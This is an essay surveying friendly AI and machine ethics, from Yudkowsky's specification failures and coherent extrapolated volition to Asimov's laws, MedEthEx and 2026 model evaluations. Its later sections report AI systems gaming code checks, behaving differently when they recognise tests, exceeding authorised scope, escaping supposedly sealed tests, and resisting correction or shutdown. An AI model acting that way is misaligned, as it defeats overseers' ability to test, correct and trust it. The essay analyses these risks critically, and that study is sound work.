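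In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided the builder's work into three problems. He thought keeping a machine's goals fixed while it rewrites itself was relatively straightforward, at least in theory. Choosing something nice for the machine to do was harder, and designing a goal system that would not automatically wipe out humanity, whatever its makers intended, was the hardest. He complained that people mostly argued about what the machine should do, because that is the easiest part to argue about, and compared this to planning the party after a revolution that nobody has yet won.

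### Choosing the wrong target and missing the right one

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished two ways to fail. A *philosophical failure* is an attempt to build the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. A *technical failure* happens when a machine does not work the way its makers think it does.

Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to put communism into practice. Many early communists were honest, intelligent people who expected workers to have shorter hours and better lives. They were wrong about the facts, and a programmer who wrote their plan into a machine would make the mistake permanent. Yudkowsky thought that this programmer, like one who chose libertarianism or any other favourite system, would be specifying a means when people wanted the end. A machine that wanted people to live well could find out that communism was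 failing them and try something else. Similarly, a good reasoning machine built before Copernicus could later have worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun.

His example of a technical failure is a story about the US Army, which he warned may not be true. Researchers had 100 photographs of a forest with camouflaged tanks and 100 without. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half perfectly, but in the army's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A rule about tanks and a rule about weather both fitted the examples, and the researchers didn't know which one the network had learned. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes a version in which the tanks stood in sunshine,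 which is another reason to doubt the story, but this kind of mistake does happen.

The two failures, choosing the wrong goal and misjudging what the machine will do, overlap. A builder who tells a machine to make people smile may have confused smiling with happiness, and may also be wrong about what the machine will classify as a smile. Yudkowsky wrote that in theory you should first decide what you want and then work out how to get it, but he thought that in practice it often takes deep technical understanding to see what you want.

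### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm tested moral theories by imagining an unstoppable genie. It will return in fifty years, and you must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone tells it. They called it the Golem Genie after the golem of Jewish folklore, which obeys so literally that when told to polish a dish, it polishes until the dish is as thin as paper. The genie is powerful enough to use methods nobody would expect, and it follows the exact words of a principle without common sense.

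Suppose you tell it to minimise human suffering. The surest way is to kill everyone painlessly, because people who don't exist can't suffer.

If you tell the genie to maximise pleasure instead, the outcome depends on what counts as pleasure. According to the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is something that certain brain regions add to sensations, not a sensation itself. A genie that used this definition could alter our brains so that lying motionless on the ground gave us the greatest possible pleasure. If it counted any reward signal as pleasure, including one in a computer, it wouldn't need us and could fill the available space with trillions of tiny digital minds, each running its reward signal as high as possible.

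Satisfying people's desires would leave each person to decide what is good, which sounds safer, but people's desires are often inconsistent and conflict with other people's. For example, two runners can't both win the same race. The genie could avoid both problems by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground, which would be much easier than building a utopia. Chalmers described this danger as an AI ensuring "that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

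A builder could try to prevent such results by adding rules, but many of Isaac Asimov's robot stories are about how rules go wrong. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a machine to get around any rule outside its goals, much as Omohundro expected of his chess robot. If a rule such as "do not harm humans" is part of its goals, the builder must still define "harm" and "humans". If harm means pain, the genie can again obey by altering our brains.

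These examples illustrate the *complexity of value*, the claim that people care about many different things and no short formula covers them all. Yudkowsky gave the example of wishing for your mother to get out of a burning building. A genie that only increases her distance from the building might throw her out of it. You also wanted her alive and unburned, but each correction leaves out something else. He argued that the full list of your judgements is finite, because your brain is, but still long. He also thought that one omission could ruin the result. A machine that captured every human value except our dislike of boredom might have us repeat a single perfect experience for ever. But that example removes a whole value, so it doesn't show that small errors in many values would be just as bad.

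### Testing the premises

Thought experiments can hide weak steps, so the philosopher John Danaher set out the argument behind this one in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies:

1. If something is vastly more powerful than us and has goals that contradict or undermine ours, doom is likely to follow.
2. Any superintelligent AI that we create is likely to be vastly more powerful than us.
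3. Its goals are likely to contradict or undermine ours.
4. Therefore, if we create a superintelligent AI, doom is likely to follow.

Danaher considered premise 1 relatively uncontroversial, though it is plausible only if the goals conflict seriously. He noted that some people dispute premise 2 because they think we could confine a superintelligence so that it couldn't act on the world. He concentrated on premise 3 and the obvious reply to it, that we could simply program the machine to want what we want.

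Danaher found this reply ambiguous because it does not specify who "we" are. People want incompatible things, and some want violent or self-destructive ones, so a machine that shared the goals of everyone, or of a few people chosen at random, could still be dangerous. He therefore replaced "our goals" with the best available moral goals or rules. The revised reply claims both that we could give a machine this morality without much difficulty and that such a machine would be friendly.

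Muehlhauser and Helm dispute both claims. The genie examples suggest that a machine with a respectable moral theory might still be unfriendly, because a powerful being that enforces the theory literally can produce terrible results. The tank story suggests that giving a machine the right morality could be difficult, because a machine that learns from examples may learn the wrong rule. In Yudkowsky's terms, the genie's makers risk a philosophical failure, while the tank researchers suffered a technical one.

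Even if both attacks succeed, they show only that some easy ways of making a machine friendly would fail, which does not establish premise 3. Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they could not show this for every moral theory, and listed thirteen that they had no room to consider. The genie is also a strange machine, because it has to accept one principle, apply it literally and refuse all correction, and nobody has to build one like that. The examples are a good argument against writing a moral theory directly into a superintelligence, but a weaker one against building a machine that learns what people want and accepts correction.

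### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed a machine of this kind in 2001. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky used this proposal to illustrate technical failure. He suggested that the machine might count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human face, and that a superintelligence might then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that many researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled Hibbard out because Hibbard had published his.

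In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that the example assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a person. He also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one simple type of neural network. He added that even networks of that type could learn to tell a smiley from a person.

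In an email exchange that June, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human face. But sorting pictures into good and bad also requires information about what the person who wants them sorted has in mind. He imagined training data with three human smiles marked as good and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as bad. The rule "human smiles are good" fits this data, and so does "anything shaped like a smile is good". The builder wouldn't notice the difference until the machine came across or made smiley faces. Yudkowsky did not think more intelligence would solve this, because a smarter machine could understand both rules and still have no reason to prefer the one its builder meant.

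Hibbard replied that people face the same ambiguity and still understand one another. If a machine's reward depends on agreeing with people, it will learn to classify things as they do, and nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being. He had also given up hard-wiring. In his 2004 design, the machine keeps learning from human agreement, so feedback could correct an early mistake. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine would now have to recognize that tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" do not count as human agreement. He compared the other protections Hibbard later proposed to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. One of these was to count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that the machine would have no reason to kill unhappy ones.

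Feedback can correct a bad classification, as Hibbard argued, but only if the machine makes its mistakes where people can see them and people can still change the machine. Yudkowsky worried about what happens when the machine's circumstances change. A weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so a rule to produce smiles leads to the same behaviour as the intended rule to please people. Once the machine is powerful enough to make its own smiles, the two rules lead to different behaviour, and by then it may also be able to resist correction. A machine whose goal is approval also has a reason to manipulate the people who give it. Anthropic saw a small version of this problem when a model learned to fool the automatic checks on the code it wrote instead of doing the work.

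### Goals that stay the same

Even a machine with exactly the right goals could lose them while rewriting itself. The usual answer is that it would avoid changing its goals, as in a version of Yudkowsky's murder pill example, where Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people.

Gandhi knows what the pill does, but a machine might have to make a million changes to its own code without being sure what each would do. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the goals would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require cutting the risk from each change to about one in a hundred million.

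Yudkowsky hoped that a machine could prove that its changes to itself were safe. Engineers already do something similar for computer chips with 155 million transistors, which they can't repair after sale. A person chooses the main steps, a program turns them into a formal proof, and a simpler program checks it. A formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps.

The main objection is that a proof needs an exact statement of what it proves. Engineers can define exactly what it means for a chip to multiply correctly, but nobody can do the same for friendliness. Hibbard also objected that effective learning systems tend to use random changes and "crazy ideas", which are hard to reconcile with a proof that certain things will never happen. He doubted that anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly for ever, and thought that making friendliness more likely was about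 the best people could do. Stable goals also don't help if the original goals are bad, since a murderous machine would refuse to be made kind.

### Learning values from people

Hibbard's design is one of many in which the machine learns its values from people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical agenda compared this with learning to recognise cats. Nobody can write a rule that identifies every picture of a cat, but a program can learn to recognise cats from examples, and perhaps a program could learn human values the same way.

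Friendliness is hard to specify partly because people are unreliable judges of what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they secretly swapped in the other photograph. Very few men noticed the swap, and the rest explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some praised the woman's smile when they had chosen a solemn face.

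A machine that learns values by watching what people do has to separate their values from their mistakes, and behaviour alone does not show which is which. If a man who says he wants to stop smoking buys cigarettes, his behaviour fits a desire to smoke, but it also fits a desire to stop combined with a weak will. A 2004 method that Muehlhauser and Helm cite treats inconsistent choices as random departures from a person's true preferences. It would probably misjudge the smoker, because his lapses are not random.

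Muehlhauser and Helm suggested using brain research to find people's true preferences. People seem to have one system for habits and another for deliberate planning, and perhaps only the planning system shows what they would endorse on reflection. If so, a machine could ignore choices that come from habit. But someone would first have to make the value judgement that deliberation deserves more authority than habit.

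### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should work out what people would want under better conditions. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He decides to take box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky called this second kind of wanting Fred's *volition*.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* extends the idea to humanity. The machine would predict what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on those wishes where they agree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

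The machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Yudkowsky imagined that our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. In that case, the machine should not encourage us to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. If human wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the machine should consult a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

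Because the machine would follow our extrapolated wishes, the proposal avoids making today's morality permanent and could allow for moral progress. A machine that enforced the conventional morality of 1700 would have protected slavery. The proposal's main weakness is that people's values might not converge, however much they learned. Muehlhauser and Helm favoured this approach but listed convergence as an open question, along with whose values to include and how to extrapolate them. Different methods of extrapolation could give different answers. The machine could use the method people would choose under ideal conditions, but it would already need a method to work out which one they would choose.

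People might also reject the result. Yudkowsky thought a helpful friend should go no further than you would readily agree to, because people are too inclined to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". He thought a machine needed different precautions, but under his proposal people would still have to trust predictions about selves they might not recognise.

### Do language models already know what we value?

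Language models have made friendliness look much easier to specify. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate solution to the specification problem. He observed that it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when their words meant something else.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues usually replied to such arguments that they had never doubted a superintelligence would understand human values, only that it would care about them. Barnett accepted this, but said they had also thought it difficult to produce a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can. An AI that understands human values doesn't necessarily provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly,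 so Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a similar model whether an outcome was good.

Barnett had good evidence that the earlier writers thought this would be hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI, and explained that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. In 2010, Yudkowsky applauded a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. His colleague Rob Bensinger later said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AIs to become so good at language so early. Barnett guessed that they had expected this ability to arrive too late to help.

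This seriously weakens the Golem Genie argument. The genie is dangerous because it takes words literally, which language models generally don't do. Human values may be as complex as Yudkowsky thought, but Barnett argues that their complexity mainly shows that a machine must learn them instead of following a formula. Learning them has turned out to be easier than many people feared.

A judge of plans can be good enough to give advice but not good enough to guide a very powerful machine. Suppose a language model gives top marks to a terrible plan once in every million plans it scores. Someone who asks it about ten plans will almost never see this mistake. But a machine that searches a billion plans for the highest score will find about a thousand such mistakes, and if good plans rarely get top marks, it will probably choose one of the terrible ones.

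Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand judgement much better than a human's, and he is right that the burning-building example required only the judgements you would make yourself. But people have never had to judge plans that something far cleverer than them had selected to win approval.

### Understanding a value and acting on it

Even if Barnett is right, a large part of the problem remains, because he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. The institute's technical agenda used contraception as an analogy. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this doesn't make them think contraceptives are wrong. A machine could likewise understand exactly what its makers intended and not want to do it.

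Developers could still use a reliable judge of outcomes to check plans or train other systems. But a system trained this way might learn to win the judge's approval without producing good outcomes, the same kind of mistake as in the tank example. Bad training can also corrupt a model that can tell right from wrong. The models that turned hostile after training on insecure code could presumably still predict that people would object to being enslaved.

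### What developers found in 2026

Developers now test how models behave as well as what they know. Some results for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, are encouraging. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated situations, and that it was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits on its work or do things that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

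This rating was less favourable than the one Anthropic gave in July, when *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) described the alignment risk from Fable 5, the company's most capable public model, as very low. Anthropic raised the rating to low in its August risk report because incidents during security tests had made it less certain, according to *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), published on 1 September.

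A low rating also doesn't mean that a model has good values. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports the rating by arguing that models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that their known faults should do little harm, and that severe hidden faults affecting all of a model's behaviour are very unlikely. It also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the harm from any remaining faults. A model with bad goals could satisfy the claims about covert action and safeguards if it was too weak or too closely watched to achieve them, but neither limit would protect people from a superintelligence.

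Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result shows that it can identify what its makers want, but not how it would behave if it thought nobody was checking.

Outsiders have had limited opportunities to check Anthropic's argument. METR tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but its review of the August risk assessment was smaller. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

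Opus 5.5 also did badly on one of Anthropic's own tests, in which the company ran it as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Anthropic reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. Greater willingness to help evidently does not improve a model's judgement about whom to help.

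In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An instruction to stay within a task is much simpler than "satisfy people's desires", and such a capable model can presumably understand it. The failure therefore looks more like the model not following an instruction it understood than a problem of specification, though it may sometimes have misjudged its limits.

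Both companies responded to what they found, much as Hibbard expected. Anthropic added test scenarios based on real incidents, and OpenAI withheld its model. They could do this because the faults appeared while people could still retrain or withhold the models. But Yudkowsky feared a machine that works well throughout its development and goes wrong only when it is too powerful to correct.

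## Machine ethics and its limits for superhuman machines

Other researchers were trying to teach good conduct to machines that, unlike the ones Yudkowsky worried about, people could easily correct. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop had called for a "machine ethics" in 1987, and computer scientists and philosophers held their first symposium on it in 2005. They were mostly thinking of the next generation of robots, which would be more independent than existing machines but much less capable than people. If their methods also worked on a superintelligence, friendly AI research would have little to add.

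### Asimov's laws

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. In 1940, Isaac Asimov and the editor John W. Campbell drew up three laws for the robots in Asimov's stories. Under the First Law, a robot must not injure a person or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Under the Second Law, it must obey people unless that would break the First Law. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

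In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, the Australian consultant Roger Clarke (1993) treated Asimov's stories as a long thought experiment about whether such rules could control a machine. Many of the problems he found come from the vagueness of ordinary words. In one story, someone orders a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, which is much stronger than a person, bends it and ruins the controls. A robot also needs a definition of "human", and whoever writes it decides whom the robot will protect.

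The laws can also leave a robot stuck. In "Runaround", the story that introduced them, a robot has a weak order to approach something that could destroy it. At a certain distance its tendency to obey exactly balances its tendency to protect itself, so it walks in circles. In another story, one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another serves it, and together they kill a man without either knowingly breaking a law.

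In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which forbids robots to harm humanity and overrides his other laws. His robots had to judge what was good for humanity as a whole, and they began to manage people for their own good. Clarke identified further unstated laws that the stories depend on, including one that forbids robots to help build any robot not subject to the laws. He concluded that no set of rules could reliably constrain robots.

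Asimov needed things to go wrong to have a plot, so his stories show how rules might fail but not how often they would. The friendly AI writers also doubted that anyone could make a machine care about its laws. Asimov's stories leave this problem out. He supposed that engineers could build the laws into a robot's brain so that it would never think of breaking them, and his robots get into trouble even though they are completely obedient.

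### A First Law for software

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn part of the First Law into a working rule. They imagined a software agent that is told to free disk space and deletes irreplaceable documents to do it. To prevent this, they proposed an instruction called *dont-disturb*, which lists conditions the agent must never make false, such as "this document exists or has a copy on tape".

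The agent builds a plan one action at a time. Before adding an action, it compares the action's effects with every condition on the list. If it finds a conflict, it can try to prevent the harmful effect or make it harmless with another step, such as copying the document to tape before deleting it. Otherwise it drops the action and looks for a different plan, and if it can't find one, it refuses the order. Under a weaker instruction, *restore*, the agent tidies up after itself when it can, for example by compressing files again after reading them. Orders from people override *restore* but not *dont-disturb*.

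This rule avoids the deadlock in "Runaround". It forbids new damage but does not require the agent to repair old damage or prevent harm by others, so an agent that does nothing always complies. Weld and Etzioni left out most of the First Law's clause about harm through inaction, because an agent that followed it strictly might spend all its time looking for dangers.

Weld and Etzioni's method protects only the conditions someone has thought to list, just as a wish for your mother's rescue protects only what you remember to mention. It also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings, that nothing else changes them, and that every action has predictable effects. None of these assumptions is true for an agent on the internet. Weld and Etzioni said that relaxing them was the most important problem they had left open. Developers still test for the fault the two described,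 as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5.

### Kinds of ethical machine

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, which he also explained to general readers in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*:

- An *ethical impact agent* has effects that matter morally, whatever its design. Software that misread dates after 1999 was one.
- An *implicit ethical agent* behaves well because its designers built in safe responses, as they do in an autopilot.
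- An *explicit ethical agent* has general principles and applies them to different situations.
- A *full ethical agent* can also make and often justify moral judgements about a wide variety of situations. Moor's example is an adult human, who has consciousness, intentions and free will.

The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, thinks the step from ethical impact agents to implicit ethical agents is fairly small and the step to explicit ethical agents is much bigger. He sees a huge gap between explicit and full ethical agents, which would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence.

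Moor's scheme ranks machines by how well they can handle moral questions, so a machine's rank is little evidence of whether it is friendly. A full ethical agent could still choose to do wrong, as people do. Language models are also hard to place in the scheme. Like an explicit ethical agent, they can apply a principle to a new case and give reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. For example, when Claude explained how it had added two numbers, its explanation did not match the method it had used.

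In *Moral Machines* (2009), Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen classified machines by how they acquire their ethics. In a *top-down* design, engineers start from a moral theory and work out how a machine could apply it. In a *bottom-up* design, the machine picks up good behaviour through learning or simulated evolution. A *hybrid* design combines the two.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, found little agreement in the field about which design to use. Researchers had suggested the Golden Rule, Kant's ethics, utilitarianism, neural networks, and letting populations of programs compete for the "survival of the most moral". Top-down designs can apply a theory too literally, as the Golem Genie does, and bottom-up designs can learn the wrong thing, like the network that learned about weather instead of tanks. A hybrid can use each method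 to check the other, unless both fail in the same situation.

### A machine that learned medical ethics

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, working with Chris Armen, built a small hybrid. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) describes two of their programs. The earlier one, Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, multiplied each person's likely pleasure or displeasure by its probability and recommended the action with the highest total. The team thought a machine could do this arithmetic at least as well as a person, but they rejected Bentham's theory because it could permit killing one person to save five.

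The team preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. But Ross gave no method beyond intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. They designed their second program, MedEthEx, to learn such a method from examples.

MedEthEx deals with one kind of case, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are preventing harm, improving the patient's life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as irrational fear.

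The researchers gave the program four cases with the answers that ethicists agreed on.

| Case | Harm that treatment would prevent | Improvement it would bring | Fully autonomous refusal? | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | Severe | Large | Yes | Accept |
| Patient refuses a drug that only eases symptoms because of false rumours about its safety | None | Some | No | Accept |
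| Patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself he is healthy | Some | Some | No | Try again |
| Depressed patient refuses simple surgery on a growth that has ruined his social life | None | Large | No | Try again |

For each possible action, the program receives a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. In the chemotherapy case, trying again scores +1 for preventing harm, +1 for improving the patient's life and −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores −1, −1 and +1. Subtracting the second set from the first gives +2 for preventing harm, +2 for improving the patient's life and −2 for autonomy.

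Each case also provides an example of a wrong answer if the two actions are swapped. MedEthEx then uses *inductive logic programming*, a method that searches for logical rules covering all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Let H, B and A be one action's lead over the other on preventing harm, bringing benefit and respecting autonomy. The program concluded that an action is better if at least one of these is true:

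- A is at least 3
- H is at least −1, B at least −3 and A at least −1
- H is at least 1 and A at least −2
- B is at least 3 and A at least −2

The chemotherapy case satisfies the third rule because H is 2 and A is −2. Under the rules, the health worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and the patient would suffer some preventable harm or miss a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise, the health worker should accept the decision.

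Three levels of harm, three of improvement and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. The rules accept the patient's decision in all nine cases where it is fully autonomous and in two of the other nine. The program therefore needed only four examples to cover the remaining 14 cases. It also found that even moderate harm justifies another attempt, but a moderate benefit does not. Anderson and colleagues considered this philosophically interesting. It supports Ross's view that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good.

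But people made most of the ethical judgments. Ethicists chose the duties and supplied the answers, and someone still has to judge how severe the harm would be and whether a frightened patient is deciding freely. Where the program had no examples, it treated its rules as correct until an expert gave it a counterexample. That is sensible for an adviser that a doctor can ignore and its makers can retrain, but much less sensible for a machine whose first mistake might be impossible to correct.

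The Andersons hoped that machines would eventually follow such principles, and thought this more realistic than Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies. They suggested that the fear of an ethical machine later coming to favour itself stems from our experience of people, whom evolution may have made selfish, and that a machine need not share this trait. However, Omohundro's chess robot protects itself without being selfish, and a machine devoted to helping patients could likewise resist being switched off, because it could then no longer help them.

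### Four assumptions

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, then visiting fellows at the Singularity Institute, accepted that machine ethics suited the near future. They objected that much of it implicitly relied on conditions that might not hold for machines at least as capable as people.

They explained why this matters with a distinction from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. A *situation-action machine* follows rules for particular situations. A *choice machine* compares possible outcomes and chooses the action with the best expected result. A situation-action machine can behave well without representing any goal, as long as it only encounters situations its designers expected. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a toaster. It works well with bread but may start a fire if someone puts cloth in it, because only its designer knows what it is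 for.

Shulman and colleagues identified four assumptions of this kind.

*The machine cannot redesign itself.* A machine that can redesign itself will keep behaving well only if it does not want to replace its goals. AI agents in 2026 do not normally rewrite their own trained networks while they work, so the assumption holds in the narrow sense. But Claude models already do part of Anthropic's AI research, so they are helping to design their successors. A model with bad goals might pass them on this way without changing itself. The extra law that Clarke found in Asimov's stories would forbid this.

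As long as people are stronger than machines, even a machine with bad goals may find it worthwhile to cooperate, because people can reward or punish it. Once a machine can force its preferences on people, they are safe only if it values good outcomes in themselves. People are still stronger in 2026, as OpenAI showed when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But people can act only against what they notice, and OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

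*Tests resemble use.* This assumption is already doubtful, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Shulman and colleagues warned that a machine's knowledge, abilities, incentives and surroundings change as it becomes more sophisticated, so the same motives could produce harmless behaviour early on and a catastrophe later. The opposite problem arose in the incidents of July 2026, when models in supposedly sealed tests reached real companies.

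Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that more testing would not be enough for a machine that works in thousands of unforeseen situations. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did. They could only predict that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Similarly, the makers of a very capable AI couldn't check everything it might do, so they would have to check what it is trying to do, which nobody in 2026 can do reliably.

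*Development is gradual and supervised.* In an intelligence explosion, a machine might become too powerful to correct before anyone had finished improving its goals, and it would act on whatever goals it had. So far, development has been gradual enough for companies to find faults in one model and try to fix them in the next. Supervision is less secure, because people cannot watch everything a large group of fast agents does, as the unauthorised message board in July showed.

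Shulman and colleagues concluded that a superintelligence would have to be something close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect humanity's. This requirement may be too strong, because a machine that reliably let people correct it would not need to share every human value from the start. A choice machine with almost the right values might also be more dangerous than one with fixed habits, because it would find unexpected ways to pursue them.

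### Colin Allen's reply

Allen gave the machine ethicists' side in his comment on *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. He found little to fault in Yudkowsky's warnings about choosing the wrong target, or trusting a system under conditions it had not been tested in. But he compared them to telling an investor to buy low and sell high, because a programmer who wanted to build a friendly AI could not learn from them where to begin.

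This was a fair criticism of the chapter. The Andersons' program could do very little, but anyone could see how it worked and build a better one, which was not true of anything Yudkowsky proposed. Still, a warning can be useful before anyone has a remedy. The July incidents suggest that developers had not fully absorbed the warning about trusting systems outside the conditions in which they were tested.

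Allen also asked why Bayesian probability theory should not be enough to discover a "nice" AI if it was enough for a machine to discover the orbits of the planets. The friendly AI writers made the good point in reply that more accurate beliefs about what people want would not by themselves make a machine care about it.

Allen is right that the chapter's reference list contains nothing more recent than 2004. This is probably because Yudkowsky had written much of the text by 2006, when machine ethics had hardly begun. That does not excuse the gap in a book published in 2012, three years after Allen's own *Moral Machines*. But the complaint would be unfair to the institute as a whole, because Shulman and colleagues had discussed Wallach, Allen and the Andersons in 2009, and Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter in the same book also engaged with the field.

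Allen objected most strongly to a sentence in which Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a time when the AI is superhumanly intelligent. He called this a jump to science fiction, because Yudkowsky did not explain how the machine became so intelligent. Allen thought the route mattered because a machine that reasons from explicit principles would probably fail in different ways from one that learned its behaviour. A machine developed from self-driving cars might also pose different risks from one developed from military robots.

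Yudkowsky had described a route to superhuman AI elsewhere, in his account of the intelligence explosion. He also did not need to specify one if he only wanted to show that a machine's behaviour can change when it becomes more powerful. But Allen was right that the route affects what is likely to go wrong. The most capable AIs of 2026 grew out of systems trained to predict human text, not out of cars or battlefield machines. That route made human values easier to teach than expected, but it also led to surprises such as emergent misalignment.

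Behind Allen's complaints lies a more general disagreement about whether engineers can make progress on safety without a machine to test.

### Safety engineering instead of ethics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, shared the fear of superintelligence but thought machine ethics was the wrong response. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he argued that people have never agreed on a moral code, so no code that programmers gave a machine would satisfy everyone. He wanted machines to be safe and obey the law rather than debate right and wrong. He proposed confining dangerous systems and having boards review AI research in advance, as they already do for experiments on people.

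This advice is useful because a lock or a review board can work even if nobody knows what a machine values. But safety engineering cannot avoid ethics entirely. Weld and Etzioni's safety engineering required them to decide what counts as harm. Engineers usually make a nuclear reactor safe by listing what could go wrong and preparing for each possibility, but they can't make such a list for a machine that may be cleverer than they are. Confining much weaker systems has also proved difficult, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

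Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, was less dismissive. In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), he argued that machine ethics could make good behaviour more likely in some situations but could not guarantee it. Moral principles conflict, computers have limited time and information, and the world is too complicated for any agent to foresee all the results of its actions. These limits would be less severe for a superintelligence, but more computing power would not settle a real conflict between two values.

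Brundage also argued that solving the technical problem would not guarantee good results for society. A hospital might buy a machine that gives perfect ethical advice and ignore it whenever following the advice was too expensive. Friendly AI research has the same problem, because learning how to build a friendly machine would not enable a laboratory to stop a less careful competitor from building an unfriendly one first.

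## How much the stakes justify

Whether a danger deserves money and effort depends on how likely it is, how much it would destroy and how much the effort would reduce it. A meteorite could destroy your house, but you probably haven't reinforced the roof, because a strike is so unlikely. Defenders of friendly AI research think the possible loss is so large that even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal.

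### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A person can recover from a car theft but not from a fatal crash. A recession and a genocide differ in the same way on a larger scale. An *existential risk* threatens everyone and allows no recovery.

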